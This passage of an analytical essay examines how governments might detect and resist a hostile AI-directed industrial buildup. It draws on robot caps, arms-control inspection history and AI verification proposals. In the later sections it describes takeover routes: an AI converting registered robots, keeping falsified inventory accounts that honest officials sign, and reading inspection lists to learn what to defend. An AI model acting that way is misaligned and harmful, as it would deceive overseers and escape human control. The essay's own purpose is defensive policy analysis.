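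Staffing would still be worth tracking after low numbers became normal, because workers can report what they see or walk out. Inspectors could ask how long a site would keep running if every employee stayed home. If that time grew from two days to two months, the change would be worth investigating whatever its cause.

No single sign would show whether a buildup is hostile. A fully automated plant with a tested manual switch and an outside auditor may be safer than one with 5,000 employees who take all their instructions from an AI. In *AI 2027*, the first special economic zones are full of human workers, who help build the industry of an AI that later kills them.

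### What approval adds and takes away

One view is that approval makes the people who should be watching less likely to notice a hostile buildup. Officials who backed a project have a reason to see its growth as success. If the project stops, investors lose money, local workers lose their wages, and the government may fall behind a rival. Outside observers can also find nothing suspicious, because each factory is where the plan said it would be.

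The opposite view is that approval creates evidence. A lawful project needs land, power, loans and insurance, and each of these leaves a contract or permit that people can compare with what is on the site, as they did with the turbine permit at the Colossus data centre. Permits can also give inspectors the right to enter an approved site from its first day, whereas a secret site has to be found before anyone can inspect it.

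Both views can be right, depending on what the approval requires. In *AI 2027* governments speed up the zones by waiving red tape, which removes many of the records that would have made the zones easier to check. President Trump took a milder step in this direction in July 2025, when he ordered US agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres, partly by identifying projects that could skip detailed environmental review. Delay does real harm, and most of these rules have nothing to do with AI. But a government could issue permits faster and still require the developer to file the plans, the owner's name and the number of generators.

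How the approvers decide also matters. In the hypothetical case of 1,000 projects, if regulators refuse 90% of hostile proposals and 10% of harmless ones, the chance that an approved project is hostile falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. If the regulators depend on the AI's advice and refuse 10% of both kinds, the chance stays at one in 1,000. An approval is therefore evidence of safety only if the people who gave it could have recognised a hostile project and were free to refuse it.

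### Capping the number of robots

Another response is to limit the rate of approved growth. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes this as part of an agreement between the United States and China. AI Futures Project staff call the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

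*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a plan in which the participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, as in *AI 2027*, but would monitor it much as they monitor the data centres. They would let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year, and companies would trade permits within that limit. In the scenario, the American cap reaches 80 million robots in 2032, and demand is so strong that a permit costs about $200,000.

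A cap of fourfold growth a year allows two doublings a year. Growing 100-fold at that rate takes 3.3 years, which would leave more than two and a half years after a nine-month response. Rodriguez and Cox describe the cap as one doubling a year, in which case 100-fold growth would take 6.6 years. The two accounts may refer to different quantities, but anyone who relies on the cap for warning would need to know which rate applies.

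A cap would also create a register, so an unlisted robot would be a violation whatever it was doing, which is a much clearer signal than fast growth. But a 1% error in a register of 80 million would hide 800,000 robots. And a permit that costs twice as much as the robot gives ordinary companies a strong reason to cheat. Inspectors might then find thousands of unregistered machines whose owners only wanted to save money, and a hostile buildup would be hidden among them.

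The cap does not address conversion. If one AI commanded ten million registered robots, every one of them could still have a valid permit when the AI turned them against people. A limit on how many machines any single controller may command, or a requirement that people be able to disable them, would address this more directly. The plan includes ways to destroy robots if the agreement collapses, either by bombing them or by having them destroy themselves. The LessWrong reviewer asks how reliable these methods would be.

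He expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the total. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, he writes, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had. He also expects Americans to split along party lines, with Democrats wanting low caps to protect jobs and Republicans wanting high ones to create wealth. He suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

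Before anyone can divide the total, they have to agree on what to count. AI Futures Project researchers concede that this is unsolved. Governments can compare chips by the number of calculations they perform each second, but robots have no natural measure of performance. The choice of definition changes the count enormously, as Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 production show:

| What counts as a robot | Made in 2025 |
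|---|---|
| Humanoids only | 16,000 |
| Humanoids and four-legged robots | 97,000 |
| The above and robotic arms | 667,000 |
| The above and drones | About 17 million |
| The above and wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 50 million |

The widest definition of a robot gives about 3,000 times as many robots as the narrowest. A cap based on a narrow definition would leave out drones, which are already used as weapons in Ukraine, and one based on a wide definition would require governments to issue permits for robot vacuum cleaners.

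Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty with much smaller bills. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) examines two of them. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025 covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, or with a shape resembling a human silhouette. It is unclear whether this includes robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which have become popular and pose the same security risks. The GUARD Act of 2026 covers robots that move on two or four limbs, so it leaves out those wheeled robots and any with six legs.

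Both bills use a robot's shape as a proxy for what it can do on its own. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, blames this partly on the lack of a usable measure of autonomy, since the international standard for robot vocabulary offers little guidance on assessing it. The foundation expects definitions based on today's shapes to go out of date quickly and has published its own classification for legislators to use.

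A definition based on abilities would be better suited to takeover risk. A paper from RAND singles out the combination of highly general AI with robots that can move freely and handle objects dexterously. It finds no straightforward rule that would limit the risky combinations without holding back innovation. A software update could also bring a robot under the definition after it is sold, so a register would have to record what software each robot runs and who can update it.

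## Borrowing from arms-control inspection

Someone would have to check a robot register, a limit on growth or a declared factory. Governments have done similar work on weapons since the IAEA began inspecting nuclear sites around 1960. Since then, inspectors have caught some cheating, but they have also made routine visits to a country while it ran a large secret weapons programme nearby.

### Counting nuclear material

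In countries that have promised not to build bombs, the IAEA counts uranium and plutonium in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. How often inspectors need to check depends on the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the guideline that the time to detect a loss should roughly match the conversion time.

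The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the goals are the agency's long-standing ones. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a state takes the material on a random day and that every check finds any loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for noticing a loss | Chance that a check comes before the bomb parts are ready |
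|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month | 23–33% |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month | 23–70% |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months | 33–100% |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year | 25–100% |

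For the most dangerous material, a monthly check would usually come too late. The conversion times are cautious, however, because they apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb, and they leave out final assembly.

Inspectors have mostly kept to the schedule. In 2000 they fully met the timeliness goals at 85% of the 276 facilities that held material usable in a bomb without further enrichment, according to FDD (2017). That figure measures whether they did the planned checks, not how many cheats they would have caught.

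Factory inspectors could borrow the idea of setting the interval between visits by how fast someone could convert a plant or machine to hostile use. Quarterly visits might be enough at a car plant that would need six months to retool for weapons. They would be nearly useless for a warehouse robot that needs only new software and might be converted in an afternoon. The significant quantity is harder to borrow. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous in any country, but the number of robots that could overpower a government depends on the forces it has.

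### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it had been close to work that inspectors were already monitoring, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress.

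The earlier inspectors had done their job of confirming that Iraq still had the material it had declared, but they had little power to look for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Where it is in force, the agency tries to establish that the whole country has no undeclared nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in one recent year the agency could vouch only for the declared material in 45 countries without the protocol.

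Most inspection still takes place at declared sites. Between July 2021 and June 2022 the IAEA made 2,262 inspections but only 140 additional visits under the protocol.

Inspectors sometimes catch a lie by measuring. In 1992, within months of their first inspections in North Korea, they analysed samples and concluded that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. But they can miss sites they haven't been told about. An Iranian opposition group publicised Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 before inspectors knew about it. Similarly, a register of factories would probably help inspectors catch false figures at listed plants but leave them dependent on intelligence and informants to find unlisted ones.

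### Iran and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the clearest case of governments designing an agreement around warning time. Before the deal, American negotiators estimated that Iran would need two to three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. They aimed to extend this "breakout time" to at least a year.

Iran added those months by cutting the number of centrifuges enriching uranium from about 10,000 to 5,060, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about ten tonnes to 300 kilograms. Better sensors could not have lengthened the breakout time. Halving the centrifuges would have roughly doubled it, to between four and six months. The rest of the gain came mostly from shrinking the stock, because uranium that is already partly enriched needs much less further work.

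The equivalent for robots would be to limit both the factories and the finished machines that one controller could use. Limiting only factories would leave a large fleet ready for conversion, just as limiting only centrifuges would have left Iran with ten tonnes of partly enriched uranium.

Under the deal, any dispute with Iran over inspectors' access to a suspicious site also had to end within 24 days. That is short compared with a one-year breakout time, but a buildup that doubled every two weeks would more than triple in 24 days.

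Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. Inspectors reported the growing uranium stock throughout, so outsiders could see the warning time shrinking. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer confirm where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were.

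### Monitoring at the factory gate

In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Compliance there was hard to check because the first stages of the two missiles looked much alike.

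American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant from 1988 to 2001, up to 30 at a time. They could check any departing vehicle big enough to carry the banned missile. They measured containers, X-rayed some of them, and could have a few opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. Both teams checked each shipment as it left, so the delay was hours instead of the weeks or months between nuclear inspections.

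The inspectors never reported a banned missile leaving Votkinsk. They did have disputes, including one in 1990 over the X-ray machine, during which missiles left without being scanned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new banned missile, but gate monitoring had ended in 2001 and had covered only one Russian plant. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Gate monitoring would suit a factory that makes humanoid robots or armed vehicles. Inspectors could check each machine against the register as it left, and a sensor could check for weapon mounts without recording the rest of the design. Monitoring would work poorly for beetle-sized drones, which could leave without a lorry. It would also miss robots that stayed inside and expanded the factory, so inspectors would need to count incoming parts too.

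A data centre's products leave through cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a kind of gate for them, a limit on how much data can enter or leave a group of perhaps 128 chips. The group could still answer users in text, but it could not work efficiently with other groups to train a large model. The limit would do little against an AI that had already been trained, because the AI could run within a group and send instructions as text.

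### Civilian industry and banned purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that makes enormous amounts of ordinary products. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This avoids an argument about which chemicals are inherently weapons, since a chemical such as chlorine can be legal in a waterworks and illegal in a bomb.

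Inspectors sort chemicals by risk and visit the more dangerous plants more often. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical visit, in which inspectors tour the plant, agree a plan, examine the equipment and check the records. The inspectorate makes about 240 industrial visits a year. If it spread them evenly over the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, each would get a visit about once every 20 years. Even when aimed at the riskiest plants, the visits mostly deter owners and check their paperwork, and would rarely catch a violation as it happened.

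The inspectors have been very effective with declared weapons. They confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. But after Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, the inspectorate's own investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but none ever has, partly because a government that accuses another and finds nothing suffers politically.

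Regulators could borrow the rule about purpose and let a company hold robots of any kind, as long as their number, equipment and software matched a declared job. This would cover new body shapes better than a rule that defined robots by their legs. Inspectors would need to make surprise visits routine, so that asking for one did not amount to an accusation.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can break such a rule when nobody enforces it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government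 blamed bad meat.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in effect for 14 years by then. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from military work.

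### Announcing movements in advance

The Vienna Document, which European and North American states and the countries of the former Soviet Union first agreed in 1990, covers the movement of forces. States must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise involving 9,000 or more troops or 250 or more tanks, and must invite observers to one involving 13,000 or more troops. A state that sees unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and should get one within 48 hours.

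On 11 February 2022, when Russian troops were gathering near its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for asking another state to explain unusual military activity. Russia did not answer, and it invaded 13 days later. Other governments had already seen the troops by satellite, but the procedure established that Russia would not explain what they were for. The rules also had gaps. Exercises need no advance notice if the troops taking part get no warning either, and in 2017 Russia gave the size of a large exercise as 12,700 troops, just below the level that required observers.

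For seized weapons, the useful part of arms-control inspection is the advance announcement, which gives observers a list of expected movements to check against. Commanders of robotic units could file each planned movement and software update with a separate office, whose staff could challenge anything unlisted within minutes. A person outside the robots' command network would have to file the notices, because an AI controlling the units could otherwise announce its own movements.

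New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how quickly inspections can stop. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the two sides carried out more than 300 before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and there had been no inspections for almost six of its 15 years. In 2024, four years after the inspections stopped, Wasil and colleagues cited them as a precedent for inspecting data centres.

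A replacement faces political obstacles that better sensors would not remove. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, officials worry that if they look eager for a deal, the other side will demand concessions in other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine.

### Why states refuse inspectors

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm and letting inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because an inspection that reveals enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout and defences.

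They set this out in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. A simplified version of their condition, which leaves out the lower value that states place on later gains, is that the state will keep its promise if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here, in a given period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds and τ is the chance that monitors notice it. S is what the state loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends if monitors catch the state or if it succeeds and its new weapons become obvious. The right side is the expected gain.

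Suppose that secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, costs 2 and would gain 100, and that the deal is worth 20. To deter it, monitors need a 33% chance of noticing in each period. If arming were twice as likely to succeed, they would need 88%. A fast buildup is more likely to succeed in any one period than a slow one, so its monitors need to be much more intrusive.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that limit is 60%, a deal is possible only in the slow case.

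Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq between the Gulf War and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at certain sites. One of its security offices both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his protection. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA had agents in inspection teams while it was helping Saddam's opponents. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded.

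Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without any inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could see the work. They failed to limit military aircraft. American officials ruled out a limit because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and the military one began. Inspectors might have settled the question, but Britain opposed them because it feared other countries would discover how few weapons it had.

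The 1987 missile treaty succeeded after the two sides reduced what inspectors could learn. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret plants. It settled for inspection at one gate, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Other scholars argue that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators did prove it after the invasion, at modest cost. That is weak support for an inspection regime, because the investigators had an occupying army behind them and Saddam's officials in custody. Their model also assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent state. False alarms might be common in an industrial boom, and a government that expected false accusations would have another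 reason to refuse inspectors.

Robot factories and data centres resemble the aircraft plants more than the battleships. The dilemma is milder when a government inspects its own territory, but its inspectors would still list sites, guards and shutdown switches, and an AI that read the list would learn what to defend. The inspectors should keep the list off any network the AI can reach.

### Three proposals for AI

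Researchers have adapted these tools to agreements between states about AI. Three overviews cover much the same methods but organise them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, draws on 18 interviews with experts.

| | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they organise methods | By whose permission inspectors need | By the source of evidence, in six largely independent layers | By the goal: locating chips, ruling out large training runs, confirming that test results are genuine |
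| Main methods | Satellites, customs and bank data, informants; site inspections; chips that report their location or use | Features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, power sensors, informants, interviews, spying | Counting chips and keeping them under watch, devices fitted to chips, limits on data flow |
| Available soonest | The first group, which states already use for other agreements | Informants, interviews and spying | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras |
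| Hidden data centres | Satellites, especially infrared images | Mainly people and records; satellites as a supplement | Following chips through the supply chain |

They disagree most about satellites. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, partly because many small sites can work together. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, so their preference seems right for small sites.

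Baker and colleagues make the strongest claim, that each of their six layers could eventually verify an agreement without the others. But they say the layers based on chips and sensors could probably be defeated until researchers solve a list of open problems. Scher and Thiergart think one device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test, but that most of their other methods need years of research. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely mostly on people, as the older treaties did.

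All three proposals are about computing, and none is designed to find a robot factory. Their methods that rely on people would transfer easily, since a worker can report a weapons line just as well as a secret training run. Chip devices might transfer to the computers inside robots. The proposals also focus on large amounts of computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips over several months. A hostile AI that already existed might direct a buildup with less.

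### If concealment improves faster than detection

Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others notice. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50, and the difference between the scores determines the chance that inspectors will notice a secret programme. The chance is about even when the scores are equal, and it never falls below 10%.

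Allison and Herzog assumed these scores to reflect a general view that detection is ahead today, and nobody has measured either quantity. The concealment score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies improve AI and manufacturing for commercial reasons. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved their methods after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and the Khan network.

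The results below are the chances that at least one programme goes unnoticed within ten years, if states make an average of one attempt every 20 years. In the last two columns, states make attempts up to four times as often once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Initial doubling time of the concealment score | Usual upgrades to detection | Early, large upgrades | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Early, large upgrades, more attempts |
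|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Seven months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

With moderate growth, early investment in detection removes most of the risk. With the fastest growth, this investment hardly helps unless better detection also discourages states from trying, and even then the risk stays above 50%. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technologies themselves or reduce the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

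The percentages are useful only for comparing policies inside the model, because the results depend heavily on the assumed starting gap between detection and concealment. In the slowest case, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. Under the same equations, this would happen after about two years if detection had started at 30 instead of 50, and would not happen within the ten years if it had started at 80. Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable when the starting gap changes by 20%, but there is no evidence that the true gap lies within that range.

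The pattern of jumps is better founded, since it rests on real cases, but it is also the most worrying part for an industrial buildup. The upgrades that followed Iraq came after a war had stopped the programme, whereas an undetected hostile buildup by an AI could leave nobody to make the upgrade. Allison and Herzog find that bringing an upgrade forward by two years can reduce risk more than doubling its size would, which is a reason to test inspection methods on factories before anyone suspects one. They exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals, so applying the model to a takeover goes beyond what they studied.

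### An AI that has signed nothing

Every arms-control tool starts with a commitment by a state. The IAEA defines safeguards as the means by which it verifies that states are keeping their commitments, and an older IAEA booklet says that states accept inspection on their own initiative, "not to deter themselves". A misaligned AI would have made no commitment, and it might operate inside a country whose government was keeping all of its commitments.

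The lack of a promise matters most for deterrence. Coe and Vaynman show that two states can always find a workable level of monitoring if the monitoring reveals nothing else, because both save money under the deal. An AI outside the agreement gets no share of that saving. In the earlier example, if the deal were worth 5 to the would-be cheat instead of 20, monitors would need a 167% chance of noticing, so no amount of inspection would deter it. People might still offer an AI something for staying within limits, but they would have to design that offer separately, and the AI would have to believe them.

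Inspection could still help people interrupt a buildup that it failed to deter, and an honest host government would make this easier. Officials with nothing to hide can admit inspectors at once, share electricity records and raid a suspicious factory, none of which Saddam Hussein's government would do. A hostile AI in a country with an honest government would therefore have much less protection from inspection than a secret state programme.

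Arms-control inspectors begin with what the government tells them. In nuclear safeguards, each state runs its own accounting system and the IAEA checks it. If an AI kept those accounts, honest officials could unknowingly sign a false declaration, and inspectors would be comparing the AI's records with the AI's factories. The inspectors would need to count some machines and parts themselves, using software from another source, even in countries they had good reason to trust.

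The IAEA's objectives are a good starting list for those counts. The agency looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production inside declared plants, and undeclared material anywhere in the country. For robots, the equivalents are registered machines that somebody has converted, weapons made in an approved factory, and unlisted sites. Before 1991 the agency concentrated on checking declared material and failed to detect Iraq's undeclared work. A watch that searched only for secret factories could miss the misuse of declared machines and plants, and an AI inside a cooperative state might never need a secret factory.

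Informants and interviews, two of Baker and colleagues' six layers, would also lose value, since a fully automated plant might have no workers to come forward or be interviewed. Inspectors could respond by requiring every large site to keep some human staff, partly as witnesses.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years of work, but that for much more capable ones it may be as hard as aligning the AI. It would therefore help more against a person who ordered an obedient AI to cheat than against an AI that had its own reasons to cheat.

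## Why buildups that were seen went unopposed

Satellites and inspectors can show that a buildup is under way, but a government still has to act on the evidence. Several governments have watched a dangerous military buildup for months or years, understood roughly what it was, and let it continue, though others have bombed what they found.

### Germany from 1933 to 1939

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and tanks. Germany broke these limits on a small scale during the 1920s, and French military intelligence knew about it. After Hitler took power in January 1933, he made rearmament the government's main priority. The army grew to roughly half a million men by late 1936, doubling about every 19 months.

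In February 1934, a secret British committee on defence spending identified Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy". Britain went to war with Germany five and a half years later, in September 1939. That was more than seven times as long as a nine-month response would have taken. But ministers halved the money that the committee wanted for the army, partly because they did not want to send soldiers to fight on the continent again.

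British intelligence also misjudged the size of the buildup. According to the historian Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* (2010, first published in 1985), the agencies badly underestimated German rearmament and later wildly overestimated it. On the eve of war, they changed their minds again and decided, mostly on faith, that Britain would win.

In November 1934, for example, Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister, told Parliament that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe and would still be well behind a year later. The following March, Hitler told visiting British ministers that he had already caught up. Hitler was exaggerating, but in May Baldwin admitted that he had been completely wrong about how fast the German air force would grow, though he stood by his figure for its size in 1934. An error in the growth rate is also the most damaging error in the warning-time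 formula.

By 1937, British planners feared that a German air attack lasting 60 days could kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. The fear of such an attack helped make confronting Germany seem too dangerous in 1938, when Britain and France let it take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Earlier estimates that were too low had also discouraged action, by making it seem unnecessary.

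More accurate reports might not have changed much. The government's Industrial Intelligence Centre studied the German war economy and gave clear warnings from the beginning, but these mostly frightened ministers into making more concessions. Wark found that Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, used intelligence to support what he already believed and ignored the rest.

The clearest chance to act came in the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France and Belgium. The Treaty of Versailles banned German troops there, and Germany had accepted the ban voluntarily in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. On 7 March 1936, Hitler sent in about 20,000 soldiers. They marched in openly, by daylight, and the French ambassador in Berlin had warned months earlier that Hitler was looking for a pretext to do so.

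France had the larger army and a legal right to respond, but its general staff counted German police and Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers and put the German force at more than 250,000. On that estimate, France would have had to mobilise fully, during a currency crisis and weeks before an election. Hitler said he was responding to France's new pact with the Soviet Union, and on the same day he offered his neighbours non-aggression treaties. Many people in Britain thought Germany was only occupying its own territory. Italy was quarrelling with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia.

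Historians now mostly agree that in 1936 opinion in Britain and France was strongly against using force and that neither army was ready to march in. After 1939, many commentators wrote that a firm response would have stopped Hitler. The American diplomat George Kennan thought, more modestly and more believably, that it would have made him slower and more cautious. Instead, the lack of a response led Hitler to conclude that Britain and France would not get in his way, and he sped up his preparations for war.

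Hitler had backed down before, in July 1934. Austrian Nazis murdered Austria's chancellor and announced that Germany was about to annex the country. Mussolini moved Italian divisions to the border, and Hitler disowned the plot. Italy could act alone and near its own territory, and the German army was still small.

### Islands, silos and an invasion force

In late 2013, China began dredging sand onto South China Sea reefs that several countries claim. The Philippines published aerial photographs in May 2014, and by early 2015 anyone could follow the work in commercial satellite images. The US Defense Department calculated that in 20 months China had created 17 times as much land as the other claimants had in 40 years.

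American commanders recognised that China's artificial islands in the South China Sea were a threat, and one called them a "great wall of sand" in March 2015. The United States could have imposed sanctions on the dredging companies or sent warships early, but it first sent a warship close to a new island in October 2015, when most of the dredging was over. China said the islands would shelter fishermen and support weather forecasting and rescues at sea, and other claimants already had outposts with runways. In September 2015, President Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the islands. Images showed anti-aircraft guns there by the end of 2016, and American officials reported missiles in 2018.

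Southeast Asian governments could not agree on a response either. Their regional association decides by consensus, and Cambodia, which has close ties to China, resisted criticizing it. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected much of China's claim but could not enforce the ruling. In 2018 the admiral about to take command of American forces in the Pacific told the Senate that China could now control the South China Sea in any situation short of war with the United States.

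The Chinese missile silos that researchers found in 2021 left foreign governments with even fewer options. In June, analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, identified about 120 probable silos in commercial images of a desert in Gansu province. Others soon found two more silo fields, bringing the total to about 300. China previously had about 20 silos for its long-range missiles. Work on the Gansu field had started more than a year earlier, and the US military command responsible for nuclear weapons said the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along.

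Analysts weren't sure whether China would fill every silo, but they concluded that it was greatly expanding its nuclear force. No treaty prohibited this, and the United States had 450 silos. Bombing the sites would have meant attacking a nuclear power. The American government asked for talks and raised its forecast of China's arsenal in 2030 from roughly 400 warheads to at least 1,000.

Of these buildups, observers understood Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine best. Russia massed over 100,000 troops near the border in spring 2021, then withdrew many of them. When the troops returned that autumn, American intelligence concluded that this time Russia might invade. In early December, officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps within weeks. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

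The allies disagreed about what Russia intended to do with the troops. French and German intelligence doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, partly because it stood to lose so much, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. Russia said the deployments were exercises, and the false alarm of the previous spring made that easier to believe. President Biden ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine on 8 December. Western governments threatened severe sanctions but held most of them back, arguing that sanctions imposed early would no longer deter Russia.

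The warning was still useful, because observers who cannot stop an attack can use the time to make it less damaging. Britain and the United States sent anti-tank weapons, and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the first missiles landed.

### Two buildups that met force

In March 2007, Israeli agents copied photographs from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed the inside of a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, and analysts recognised it as a nuclear reactor like one in North Korea. Satellites had already photographed the building, but its purpose was not clear from the outside.

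Israel asked the United States to bomb the building in Syria. American intelligence was highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush proposed diplomacy instead. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed the building on its own, before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for over ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The attack came about six months after the photographs.

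Inspectors had been reporting on Iran's uranium for years when, in March 2025, the director of US national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On 12 June, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

Iran's breakout time had already shrunk to days by 2023, but an attack became less risky for Israel in 2024. That year Israel destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to strike back. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran still fired hundreds of missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel.

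The table compares the six buildups by what stood in the way of an attack.

| Buildup | Likely cost of attacking it | Who would have had to act | Deadline that observers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| German troops in the Rhineland | A war for which France thought it needed full mobilisation | France, preferably with Britain and Italy | None |
| Chinese islands | Conflict with a nuclear power | The United States, with a divided region | None |
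| Chinese silos | Possible nuclear war | The United States | Several years |
| Russian troops | Conflict with a nuclear power | NATO members, which disagreed about the threat | Weeks |
| Syrian reactor | Limited retaliation | Israel alone | The reactor's start-up, months away at most |
| Iranian enrichment | Missile attacks, with weakened defences | Israel, then the United States | Days to enrich enough for a bomb, if Iran chose to |

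The buildups that met force were not consistently more visible than the others. Syria's reactor was the hardest to identify, and Iran's programme was among the best documented in the world. The difficulty and risk of attacking, and the number of governments that had to agree, fit the pattern better. In *Nuclear Politics*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that whether a state can build a bomb unimpeded depends on its power relative to its enemies and on whether a capable ally will defend it. Syria was weak relative to its enemies and had little prospect of such an ally defending it.

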